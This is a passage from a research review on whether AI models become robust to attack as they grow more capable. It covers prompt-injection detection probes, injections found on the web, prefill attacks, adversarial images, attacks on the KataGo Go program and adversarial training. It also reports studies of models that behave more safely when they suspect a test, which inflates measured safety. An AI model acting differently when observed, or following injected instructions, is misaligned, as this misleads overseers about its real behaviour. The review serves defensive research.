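This dispute matters less for robustness than it may seem, because a developer can tell a model in one sentence that it is an AI. Tracking who wrote what is more useful against prompt injection, and pretraining teaches it much more directly, since a model can't predict a forwarded email or a court transcript well without it.

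Berglund and colleagues also tested whether models can act on something they have only read about in training. They fine-tuned base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, then asked how Pangolin would answer a question without mentioning German in the prompt. The models failed after ordinary fine-tuning, but began to succeed when the researchers added 300 paraphrases of each description. Larger models did better. When the prompt named only the company behind Pangolin, the models had to combine two facts, and they succeeded only sometimes. So models can act on what they have read, at least for simple behaviours. But this took hundreds of paraphrases in a small fine-tuning set, and it's unclear how well it works for scattered descriptions in a huge pretraining collection.

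The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, measures models' self-knowledge with more than 12,000 questions in 16 tasks. The sample questions in Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* include counting the tokens in a sentence and predicting one's own answer to an earlier prompt. In another, the model must write its next reply in English if it can bake a pizza and in Italian if it can't. In some questions, the model must judge whether a piece of text should lead a model that sees it to conclude that it is still in testing. Several begin by stating that the model is a language model, so they test whether it can use that fact. UK AISI's version of *SAD* contains a subset of five tasks called SAD-mini.

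Chat training made little difference to the scores. In the SAD-mini results listed in TakeoverBench's *Situational Awareness*, it raised Llama 2 13B's score from 42% to 49%, barely changed the 70B model's (50% to 51%), and lowered the 7B model's from 47% to 39%. GPT-4 scored 45% as a base model and 50% as a chat model in the Stanford ranking, although that ranking doesn't score every model on the same questions. Scores rose far more across model generations. The newest on TakeoverBench are 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85% for Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, compared with 61% for the GPT-4 of June 2023.

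SAD may partly measure general ability. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) reports that SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on a general knowledge test. It calls the evidence for situational awareness conflicted, since a model that recognises a public benchmark may have memorised it. The studies it reviews date from 2024 and 2025, so they cover older models. SAD tests self-knowledge and the ability to recognise tests, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can spot an injected instruction.

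In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the ability to recognise an attack. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking and travel tasks while some of the material it reads contains injected instructions. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict whether the latest material contained an injection. They then tested the probe on new tasks, attacks and developer instructions.

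The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case with an injection than to a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Probes on the base models reached 0.964 for Qwen3-8B and 0.945 for Qwen3.5-9B. A probe on the post-trained Qwen3-8B reached 0.975, so post-training had added very little that a probe could detect.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found something similar for the narrower distinction between commands to follow and commands that are part of a text to process. With the same plain formatting, their probe scored 0.912 on the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.948 on the finished version.

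This is good evidence that pretraining supplies much of the relevant information, although recent base models' training data may have included chat transcripts and examples of injections. It is weaker evidence that base models recognise attacks as attacks. Dong and colleagues compared the probes' signals with 128 descriptions of what the probes might be tracking. "Prompt-injection risk is present" was not the best match for any of the eight models they examined. For two Qwen models, the best match was that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond, which is closer to identifying the source of the text than to recognising an attack.

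### From recognition to resistance

Injected instructions are already common on the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,400 of them, most of which human visitors would never see. Site operators had placed about 80% of those in the main sample themselves, for purposes that included protecting content, exposing bots and manipulating reputations. The researchers then had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats, and checked all 5,200 answers by hand.

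| Models | Followed the injection | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium open models | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large open models | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed models | 0.6% | 25.1% |

Models pointed out the malicious instruction in 838 runs and followed it anyway in six of them (0.7%), for example by switching to German or adopting a style that the page demanded. They followed it in 1.7% of the other runs. Some of this difference arises because small models complied most and rarely pointed anything out. The six cases show that recognising an attack isn't always enough to make a model resist it. However, the instructions in the examples were fairly harmless, so a model might have noticed one and seen no reason to refuse.

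It was far more common for models to resist the injection without mentioning it. The closed models did this in about 70% of their runs. They may have recognised the injection without saying so, or they may have ignored it only because it was irrelevant to summarising the page.

Khodayari and colleagues also found that information about where text comes from seems to help. Models followed 3.9% of injections when they received the page as plain text, but 1.1% when they received a snapshot that preserved its structure. Plain text removes the signs that an instruction was in a hidden part of the page. (Compliance was even lower with the raw server response, at 0.2%, but about a quarter of those runs failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model.)

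These web injections were mostly copies of a few templates, and nobody had optimised them against the models. Dong and colleagues tried a stronger attack, using a language model to rewrite injections until they hijacked the agent. The probe, without retraining, could still detect the injections from the activations of models that followed them, scoring 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma 4 31B.

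Dong and colleagues then read the models' written reasoning in 634 cases where the probe had detected an injection. When models failed to resist, their reasoning usually either never mentioned the risk or mentioned it and carried on. When a model worked out an effective defence in its reasoning, the attack failed 92.9% of the time. Recognition that shapes a model's written plan is therefore a much better sign of resistance than recognition that only a probe can find. It also seems fairly easy to get models to use what the probe detects. A short warning inserted into the reasoning when the probe detected an injection cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%.

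Yu and colleagues looked for the point in a language model's stack of layers where such knowledge begins to affect action. They wrote the same commands sometimes as instructions and sometimes as text to summarise, with and without quotation marks. Their probe of the model's activations distinguished the two roles even when the quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.924 for Qwen 2.5 7B. They then subtracted the average activations for one role from those for the other to get a direction, as with the refusal vector.

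Next, they took pairs of requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator. They copied only the component of the activations along the instruction-or-text direction from the weather request into the calculator request. At layers 8, 12 and 16, this never changed which tool the model chose. At layers 18, 20 and 22, it changed the choice in 82%, 96% and 98% of cases. The probe could detect the distinction at earlier layers than those where editing it strongly affected the choice.

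Yu and colleagues also measured activations along the same direction in 192 AgentDojo runs, half of which had ended with the agent hijacked. At layers 4 and 8, these activations separated hijacked runs from resisted ones no better than chance. Later layers did better, with a best AUROC of 0.835, so the signal is related to the outcome but does not fully predict it.

Their attempts to prevent attacks support the same conclusion. In a set of runs where 34.6% of attacks succeeded, reducing the instruction-or-text signal made almost no difference. Reducing a different signal, found by comparing hijacked runs with resisted ones, cut the success rate to 21.2%. This suggests that the model's representation of whose text it is reading is partly separate from the process that determines what it does. However, the second signal transferred poorly between sources such as Slack messages and stored memories,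 and on Llama 3.1 8B a fixed edit of this kind did nothing against adaptive attacks. The models were also small and several generations old.

If models fail to use what they know, a developer might try training them to recognise attacks. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tried this for prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. They attacked ten open models of between 3 and 70 billion parameters, then asked each one whether its reply was intended or an accident. The models said they had intended 25.3% of the replies in which the attack had changed their behaviour. Even Qwen3-14B, which was best at telling these replies from its normal ones, said it had intended 12.7% of them.

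The models' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, three of the Qwen models almost always said no, whether or not there had been an attack. Models that disowned a reply mostly said that it broke a policy, that a safety protocol had failed or that they had not intended it. Nguyen and colleagues then removed the refusal direction, the same kind of vector that Kissane and colleagues studied in base models. In all six models they tried, this nearly eliminated the difference between how often a model claimed attacked replies as its own and how often it claimed normal ones. Removing random directions also reduced the difference in some models, though usually by less. Recognition in these models therefore seems to depend largely on the mechanism for refusal, whereas the argument for pretraining assumes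 that refusal depends on recognition.

Training the models to answer correctly about their earlier replies improved recognition in every model of 8 billion parameters or more, but it also made most of the models easier to attack, raising the success rate of prefill attacks by as much as 28.6 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the same weights produce both the harmful reply and the later answer about it, so training one disturbed the other. They used a light form of fine-tuning, and the models had to recognise an attack only after complying. Training a model to recognise an attack before it replies might well work better.

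### Models that suspect a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is probably being tested evaluation awareness. It makes robustness harder to measure, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look more robust than it is. Suppose that a model resists a share *r*ₛ of attacks when it suspects a test and *r*ₙ when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in a share *q*ₜ of test runs and *q*ᵤ of runs in real use, the test overstates its resistance by

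$$(q_t-q_u)(r_s-r_n)$$

For example, suppose a model resists 95% of attacks when it is suspicious and 70% when it isn't. If it is suspicious in 80% of test runs and 5% of real ones, attacks will succeed 10% of the time in the test and about 29% of the time in real use.

Tests contain many clues that they are tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists some that earlier work had identified, such as words typical of evaluations, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal conversations.

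When a model's reasoning mentions being tested, the effect on its behaviour depends on the supposed purpose of the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on 55 harmful requests that were especially likely to make it mention a test, with 500 attempts at each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of the model's abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of the model's safety.

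These figures are correlations, and some requests that look more like safety tests may also be easier to refuse. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore also inserted sentences about being tested into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. This changed how often the model complied, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the changes.

When a steering vector was used to increase the model's evaluation awareness, the share of answers mentioning a test that mentioned only a safety test fell from 43.9% to 19.4%, while the share that mentioned only a test of abilities rose from 28.9% to 57.0%. A developer who knows only that a model suspects a test 20% of the time can't tell how far its test results are off, or even in which direction. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no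 real consequences, in which case a test would understate their robustness.

According to a talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more after Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. However, adding or removing such remarks has made little difference to the behaviour of some open models.

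Developers can't stop a model from treating tests differently just by removing its remarks about being tested. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. They then resampled one model's reasoning until it no longer mentioned tests. The difference in style between test-like and ordinary tasks was still 7 percentage points, and in a smaller model it was 65. In September, OpenAI added a related caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should take the findings on evaluation awareness into account.

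Most of these experiments used harmful requests or general misbehaviour, so they don't show how much noticing a test distorts results for prompt injection. That may be hard to measure, because an email demanding a resignation letter could look like an attack, a test or both, and a skilled attacker would try to write one that looks like neither. The distortion matters especially for the claim that models become robust by default as they become more capable. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models. If more capable models are also better at noticing tests, some of their apparent gain in robustness could disappear in real use.

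## Earlier evidence from image recognition and the game of Go

Image classifiers are easier to study than chatbots in at least one respect, because they can't behave better when they suspect a test. They are also the oldest test of whether robustness comes with capability. In 2013, researchers found they could make an accurate classifier mislabel a photo by making changes too small for people to notice. Researchers have worked on defenses ever since.

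Image recognition has an unusually clear threat model. Many studies use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photos in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photo has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. In the standard test, an attacker may change every number by up to 8/255 of its range, so the set *A(x)* in the worst-case formula is a small box around the photo. An attacker who knows the network's weights can calculate which changes raise the loss fastest, and a few such steps usually fool an undefended classifier. Robust accuracy is the share of test photos that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

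### How much data and how many parameters robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. Their simple example has two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, made by multiplying a fixed list by *y* and adding random noise. The fixed numbers have a typical size of 1, while the noise in each number has a typical size proportional to *d*^(1/4).

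A classifier can learn the ordinary task from one labelled example. It multiplies the example by its label and checks whether a new input points in roughly the same direction as the result. The signal adds up over all *d* numbers in the input while the noise mostly cancels, so with high probability the error rate is at most 1%.

An attacker who may shift each number by *ε* can defeat this classifier, because its single example was mostly noise. The attacker chooses the shifts to line up with that noise, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. Averaging *n* examples shrinks the noise that the classifier has learned by a factor of √*n*. Leaving out constants, the signal contributes *d* to the classifier's score and the attack removes *εd* · *d*^(1/4)/√*n*, so the classifier withstands the attack if

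$$d>\varepsilon\,d\,\frac{d^{1/4}}{\sqrt n},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad n>\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt d$$

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning method can do much better. With fewer than roughly *ε*²√*d*/log *d* examples, every method does about as badly under attack as guessing. A CIFAR-10 photo consists of 3,072 numbers, so √*d* is about 55, and robust learning would need around 55 times as much data as ordinary learning, ignoring the constants and the size of the attack.

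In this example, enough data makes a classifier robust without training on any attacks, as the default claim predicts. This works because averaging can find only one direction, which happens to be robust. But a neural network can fit the same photos in many ways, and the theorem gives no reason to expect ordinary training to find a robust fit.

The extra data isn't always necessary. In a second example, every number in the input is +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each number back to +1 or −1 removes the attacker's small changes and needs no more data than an ordinary classifier. Schmidt and colleagues think this helps explain why robust accuracy had reached about 90% on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white images of handwritten digits, while the best published figure on CIFAR-10 was 47%.

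The size of the model matters too. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant *L*, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If *L* is small, a small change to a photo can't change the output much. They considered models with *p* parameters that fit *n* noisy examples of dimension *d* more closely than the noise should allow. For such a model, leaving out constants and logarithms,

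$$L\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model with about *n* parameters can fit the data, but its *L* is then at least about √*d*. Keeping *L* constant as the dimension *d* grows requires about *nd* parameters.

The proof uses the fact that, in high dimensions, a smooth function stays close to its average value on nearly all inputs. The chance that a single smooth function matches *n* random labels is therefore at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly *e*^*p* noticeably different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*², which rearranges to the formula above. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the same rate with different constants and uses the earlier result as a baseline.

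Bubeck and Sellke also made what they call a highly speculative estimate for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million larger photos. They guessed that its effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of values in each photo, which implies that a robust model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers were then training for robustness on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion.

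The inequality only limits how smooth a small model can be. A huge model can still be extremely jagged, so size allows robustness but doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also doesn't show what kind of training would make a large model smooth.

### Did pretraining help, or adversarial training on more data?

In 2023, Gleave and colleagues gave several reasons for hope, including that pretraining makes image classifiers harder to attack. The title of a 2019 paper by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, suggests the same. They compared three classifiers on CIFAR-10. The classifier with ordinary training labelled 96.0% of photos correctly without an attack and 0.0% under attack. Adversarial training from scratch raised accuracy under attack to 45.8%. Pretraining on a shrunken version of ImageNet, followed by brief fine-tuning on CIFAR-10,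 raised it to 57.4%.

But both stages of that third recipe were adversarial. Hendrycks and colleagues attacked the ImageNet photos throughout pretraining and the CIFAR-10 photos throughout fine-tuning. They report that pretraining without attacks "does not provide substantial robustness", and that pretraining against attacks aimed at a particular wrong label didn't either. Their result is good evidence for adversarial pretraining and evidence against the idea that ordinary pretraining is enough. Theorists have since studied adversarial pretraining in transformers, the type of network behind language models.

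Adversarial pretraining carried over well to new photos. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data, robust accuracy fell by only about one percentage point in a smaller network. Adversarially tuning just the last layer on CIFAR-10 gave 46.6% robust accuracy, slightly more than adversarial training from scratch.

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of data from that of the training method. They trained a classifier on the labelled CIFAR-10 photos and used it to label 500,000 extra photos. They then trained two new classifiers on all the photos, one in the ordinary way and one adversarially. The table also includes results without the extra photos, and its first row is from Hendrycks and colleagues.

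| Training | Extra photos | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 96.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

The extra photos raised robust accuracy by seven points, but only when the model was trained adversarially. They also restored about five of the points of accuracy on ordinary photos that adversarial training had taken away. Nearly all of the benefit came from the photos themselves rather than from knowing their labels. On another dataset, replacing the guessed labels with the true ones added at most one point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently found that unlabelled photos gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled ones gave. These results are encouraging for using pretraining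 data to improve robustness, since most of that data has no labels, but the gain in robustness depended on adversarial training.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a stronger version of the attack on a tenth of the test photos. Carmon and colleagues report that it cut the adversarially pretrained classifier's robust accuracy from 57.4% to 52.9%. Published robust accuracies are therefore upper limits, because a better attack can lower them.

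Image classifiers can also become robust without training on attacks. Carmon and colleagues trained another network to give the same answer when they added random noise to a photo. The finished classifier labels many noisy copies of a photo and returns the most common answer, and a theorem guarantees that no change to the photo below a certain size can alter that answer. Extra photos improved this method too. However, the developers still had to train the network deliberately for stability.

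### CLIP under attack

The photo collections in these experiments are tiny by today's standards, so perhaps ordinary pretraining just needed more data. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a better comparison for language models. It learned to match images with captions by training on hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs from the web. To classify a photo, it compares the photo with captions such as "A photo of a cat" and chooses the closest, with no further training on those classes.

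Training on all this data did not make CLIP robust. *Robust CLIP* (2024) reports that CLIP, like classifiers trained on labelled photos, is vulnerable to adversarial changes when it classifies photos in this way. An early method of adversarial fine-tuning raised its accuracy under attack by an average of more than 31 percentage points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

Adding more data of the same kind seems to help little. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four versions of CLIP that had the same architecture but different training data. Adding data without controlling its quality brought minimal benefits, and on some tests a version trained on 400 million images did better than one trained on a larger collection from the same source. The choice of data did affect which attacks worked. All four versions were trained on large collections,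 so the comparison can't show what happens between small and large ones.

Attackers can also target the CLIP network that processes captions. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning made this text network more robust too.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) still describes adversarial training as the de facto standard for training robust models from scratch. For CLIP, researchers also adjust the captions or add defences when the model is in use, without retraining it. The paper's method fine-tunes CLIP on attacks while staying close to the data and objective of its original pretraining. This preserved more of CLIP's ordinary accuracy, and the resulting robustness transferred better to new tasks. Ordinary pretraining therefore seems to help by giving adversarial training broad knowledge to work with.

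### Adversarial training at large scale

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the developer has to attack every training photo. With the usual ten-step attack on CIFAR-10, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. For years, researchers therefore used it mostly on small networks and datasets.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained a network with a billion parameters adversarially on more than a billion web images. To limit the computation, most of the training used small images and a one-step attack, followed by a short final stage with full-size images and a three-step attack. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the network reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, 11.4 points above the previous record. The attacks could change each value in an image by at most 4/255,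 half the limit used for CIFAR-10. Training used only this kind of limit, on the largest change to any single value. The network also beat earlier networks with the same kind of training by 13 to 14 points when attackers could make a few larger changes, so some of its resistance carried over to kinds of attack not used in training.

Gleave and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no quantitative scaling law for robustness. A year later, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, published one for adversarial training. They trained many networks on CIFAR-10 and on computer-generated photos like those in it, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

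$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training photos, and the other letters are constants the researchers fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* remains. The quality of the generated photos also matters, because better ones change *B* and *E*.

Their best network reached 74% robust accuracy, three percentage points above the previous record, after training on 300 million generated photos. The formula predicts that further growth would bring slow gains and then a plateau near 90%. People also score about 90% on the attacked photos, because the attack sometimes changes a small photo so much that its original label no longer fits. Matching human accuracy would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as the best network used. This estimate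 extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude and relies on a small comparison with people, so the exact figure means little. Still, more efficient methods look much more promising than scaling up alone.

Adversarial training with more data and larger networks raised image classifiers' accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 images from 47% in 2018 to 74% in 2024. Progress may have slowed since then, as the newest of the 98 robust models that *VanillaBench* (2026) counted on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard dates from 2024.

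### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Results from image classifiers don't rule out that a system becomes robust once it is far better than people at its task. Go programs were a good way to test this. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by playing against itself, so its training already includes an opponent trying to win. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined.

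In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers by having them play a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but couldn't see its weights. Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, this attacker tricked it into ending the game too early by passing. A simple rule about when to pass stopped the attack completely.

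The researchers then trained a second attacker against the patched program, using under 14% of KataGo's training compute. This attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. At 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any person, the attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against the version without the patch. More search helped KataGo, but at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until just before it lost the ring.

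The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, so it wins only by exploiting this weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Self-play had not exposed the weakness, probably because KataGo's only opponent shared it.

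KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the trick was under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the trick.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three stronger defences. The first was KataGo's own training on known attack positions, run for longer. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a way to win and KataGo then trained against that attacker. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design had caused the weakness. The table shows how often new attackers won against each defence, with the undefended KataGo for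 comparison. All of the attacks use rings. The December 2023 results come from FAR.AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| Go program | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo without a defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on more attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
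| Nine rounds of training, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training, fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped, but none was enough. The fresh attacker in the table could beat the defended KataGo when KataGo searched briefly, but almost never when it searched for longer. The original attack on the undefended program worked well at both settings. But the fresh attacker still needed less than 5% of the compute that had gone into the defended program, and the attacker from the last round needed 26%.

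How the defences failed is more worrying for adversarial training than the win rates. KataGo learned to beat each attacker in over 95% of games, then lost to the next one, which made a ring of a slightly different size or with different stones inside. A person who understands the trick can handle these versions about equally easily. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits.

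They still think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, because defending against any known attack took little compute. Finding new attacks took most of the compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. They suggest finding attacks faster and training against many different opponents instead of one.

Go programs may still have this weakness. The Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, August 2026) describes a livestream in which the former world number one Ke Jie said people can beat the strongest Go programs by playing in a deliberately foolish, messy way, even when the program starts with nine extra stones. A livestream remark is weak evidence about current programs, but it matches what Wang and colleagues did by hand.

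### How much carries over to language models

KataGo is a clear counterexample to the general claim that a capable enough system will be robust. But it is a poor test of the earlier argument for pretraining, which relies on what a model learns from human writing about manipulation. KataGo was trained on no text, only on its own games, in which this trick was never tried. CLIP was trained on a huge number of captions, but it only matches pictures with descriptions and can't reason about whether somebody has tampered with a picture.

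The image results are most relevant to gibberish strings, which attackers also find by computer search. Broad pretraining didn't protect CLIP against this kind of attack, which gives little reason to expect it to protect a language model. The results are less relevant to a forged email from the boss, because a language model's training text describes many similar tricks, while CLIP's training gave it no comparable exposure to altered pixels.

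The ring trick in Go lies somewhere in between. People can understand it, carry it out and explain to a beginner how to avoid it. KataGo can't use an explanation, so it needed many examples and still failed on close variants. A language model can read a warning, and a warning helped a great deal in one of the many-shot experiments described earlier. The Go results are therefore only weak evidence against latent resistance.

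Other differences make language harder to defend. An attacker on CIFAR-10 can change each pixel only slightly, and an attacker in Go has to play legal moves, but someone who plants an email for an assistant to read can write anything. The correct label for an image and the winner of a Go game are also usually clear, while people may disagree about whether an assistant should have followed an instruction. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because its narrow rules should favour the defender, and they expect open-ended applications to be harder to defend.

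The theorems apply less well to language models than the experiments do. The theorems concern small changes to long lists of numbers, but text consists of separate tokens that an attacker can't change by a fraction, so the 55-fold figure has no direct counterpart for these models.

In the experiment by Carmon and colleagues, more data improved robustness under adversarial training but not under ordinary training. If language models behave the same way, larger and better pretrained ones will gain more from adversarial training but won't become robust without it. Researchers have since tested this prediction by attacking language models of many sizes before and after adversarial training.

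## The same language models before and after adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of this prediction in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned language models of many sizes into classifiers, attacked them, trained them on the attacks and attacked them again.

The researchers mainly used Pythia, a family of ten open models pretrained on the same data, so size is nearly the only difference between them. To make each model a classifier, they replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels. The resulting classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each one on 20,000 ordinary examples of its task. They did the same with Qwen2.5, a newer family pretrained on far more data, in sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

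In six classification tasks, the model decided whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, which of two words was longer, whether two passwords matched, which of two conversations showed a more helpful assistant, and which showed a more harmless one. In a seventh task, chat versions of Qwen2.5 wrote replies to harmful questions.

All three attacks added a short string to the end of the text. One tried random tokens until something worked. The strongest, GCG, used the model's gradients to repeatedly improve ten tokens. The third, BEAST, built a string one token at a time and kept the most promising candidates. The added string doesn't change the correct answer, since a spam email with ten odd tokens at the end is still spam. Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly beforehand, because otherwise a model that was bad at the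 task would look easy to attack.

### Size without adversarial training

On film reviews, size helped a great deal. GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters, an increase of more than 50 times, made the attack succeed more often. On word length, size made no difference. Qwen2.5 gave a similarly mixed picture: larger models seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness. (The researchers used ten steps of GCG on some tasks and two on others, so success rates are comparable between sizes but not between tasks.)

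Even the smallest Pythia classifier labelled 98% of ordinary emails correctly, so the spam result isn't explained by larger models being worse at recognising spam. Chance seems to matter a lot. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a preliminary report on the same project, describes tests on copies of Pythia saved at slightly different points in the last 3% of pretraining. The choice of copy, or of the random seed, could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold. The researchers guess that training can settle on many solutions that work equally well on ordinary text, only some of which happen to be robust.

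*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with easier tests, fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and checked basic skills, such as handling negation. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were again uneven. The improvement levelled off, and on several checks accuracy fell by 10% from one size to the next.

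Even where increasing model size helps, it is an inefficient way to get robustness. Gleave (2024) said in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about the project's results at the time, that attack success on a task like spam detection had fallen from around 90% to 10%, but that this took a thousandfold increase in model size.

These results are strong evidence against the default claim, at least for gibberish strings. They are much weaker evidence against latent resistance, because the spam classifier wasn't asked whether the email had been tampered with and couldn't reason before answering. The prompts for the word length and password tasks did include a kind of warning, an instruction to ignore anything after the second word or the user's password, and the attacks worked anyway. But the ordinary training examples had nothing after those words, so a model could get them all right without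 learning to follow the instruction. The Pythia classifiers were also built on base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

Spending more on an attack had a much more regular effect than making the model larger. If *ρ* is the attack success rate and *κ* is the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly followed a straight line:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

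When success is rare, this means that *ρ* grows in proportion to *κ* to the power *a*. If *a* is one half, for example, using 100 times as much computation raises a success rate of 0.1% to about 1%. Larger models usually had a smaller *a*, so extra computation helped the attacker less, although BEAST on spam was an exception. *GPT-Red* (2026) also found that attack success rose with the attacker's computation in tests on a much newer model from the GPT-5 series.

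### Adversarial training, round by round

Howe and colleagues started from the fine-tuned classifiers and repeated three steps:

1. Attack a random part of the training set, using the current version of the model, and add 200 attacked examples with their correct labels to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 training examples from this pool and from the 20,000 ordinary examples.
3. Train the model on those 1,000 examples and save a copy for testing.

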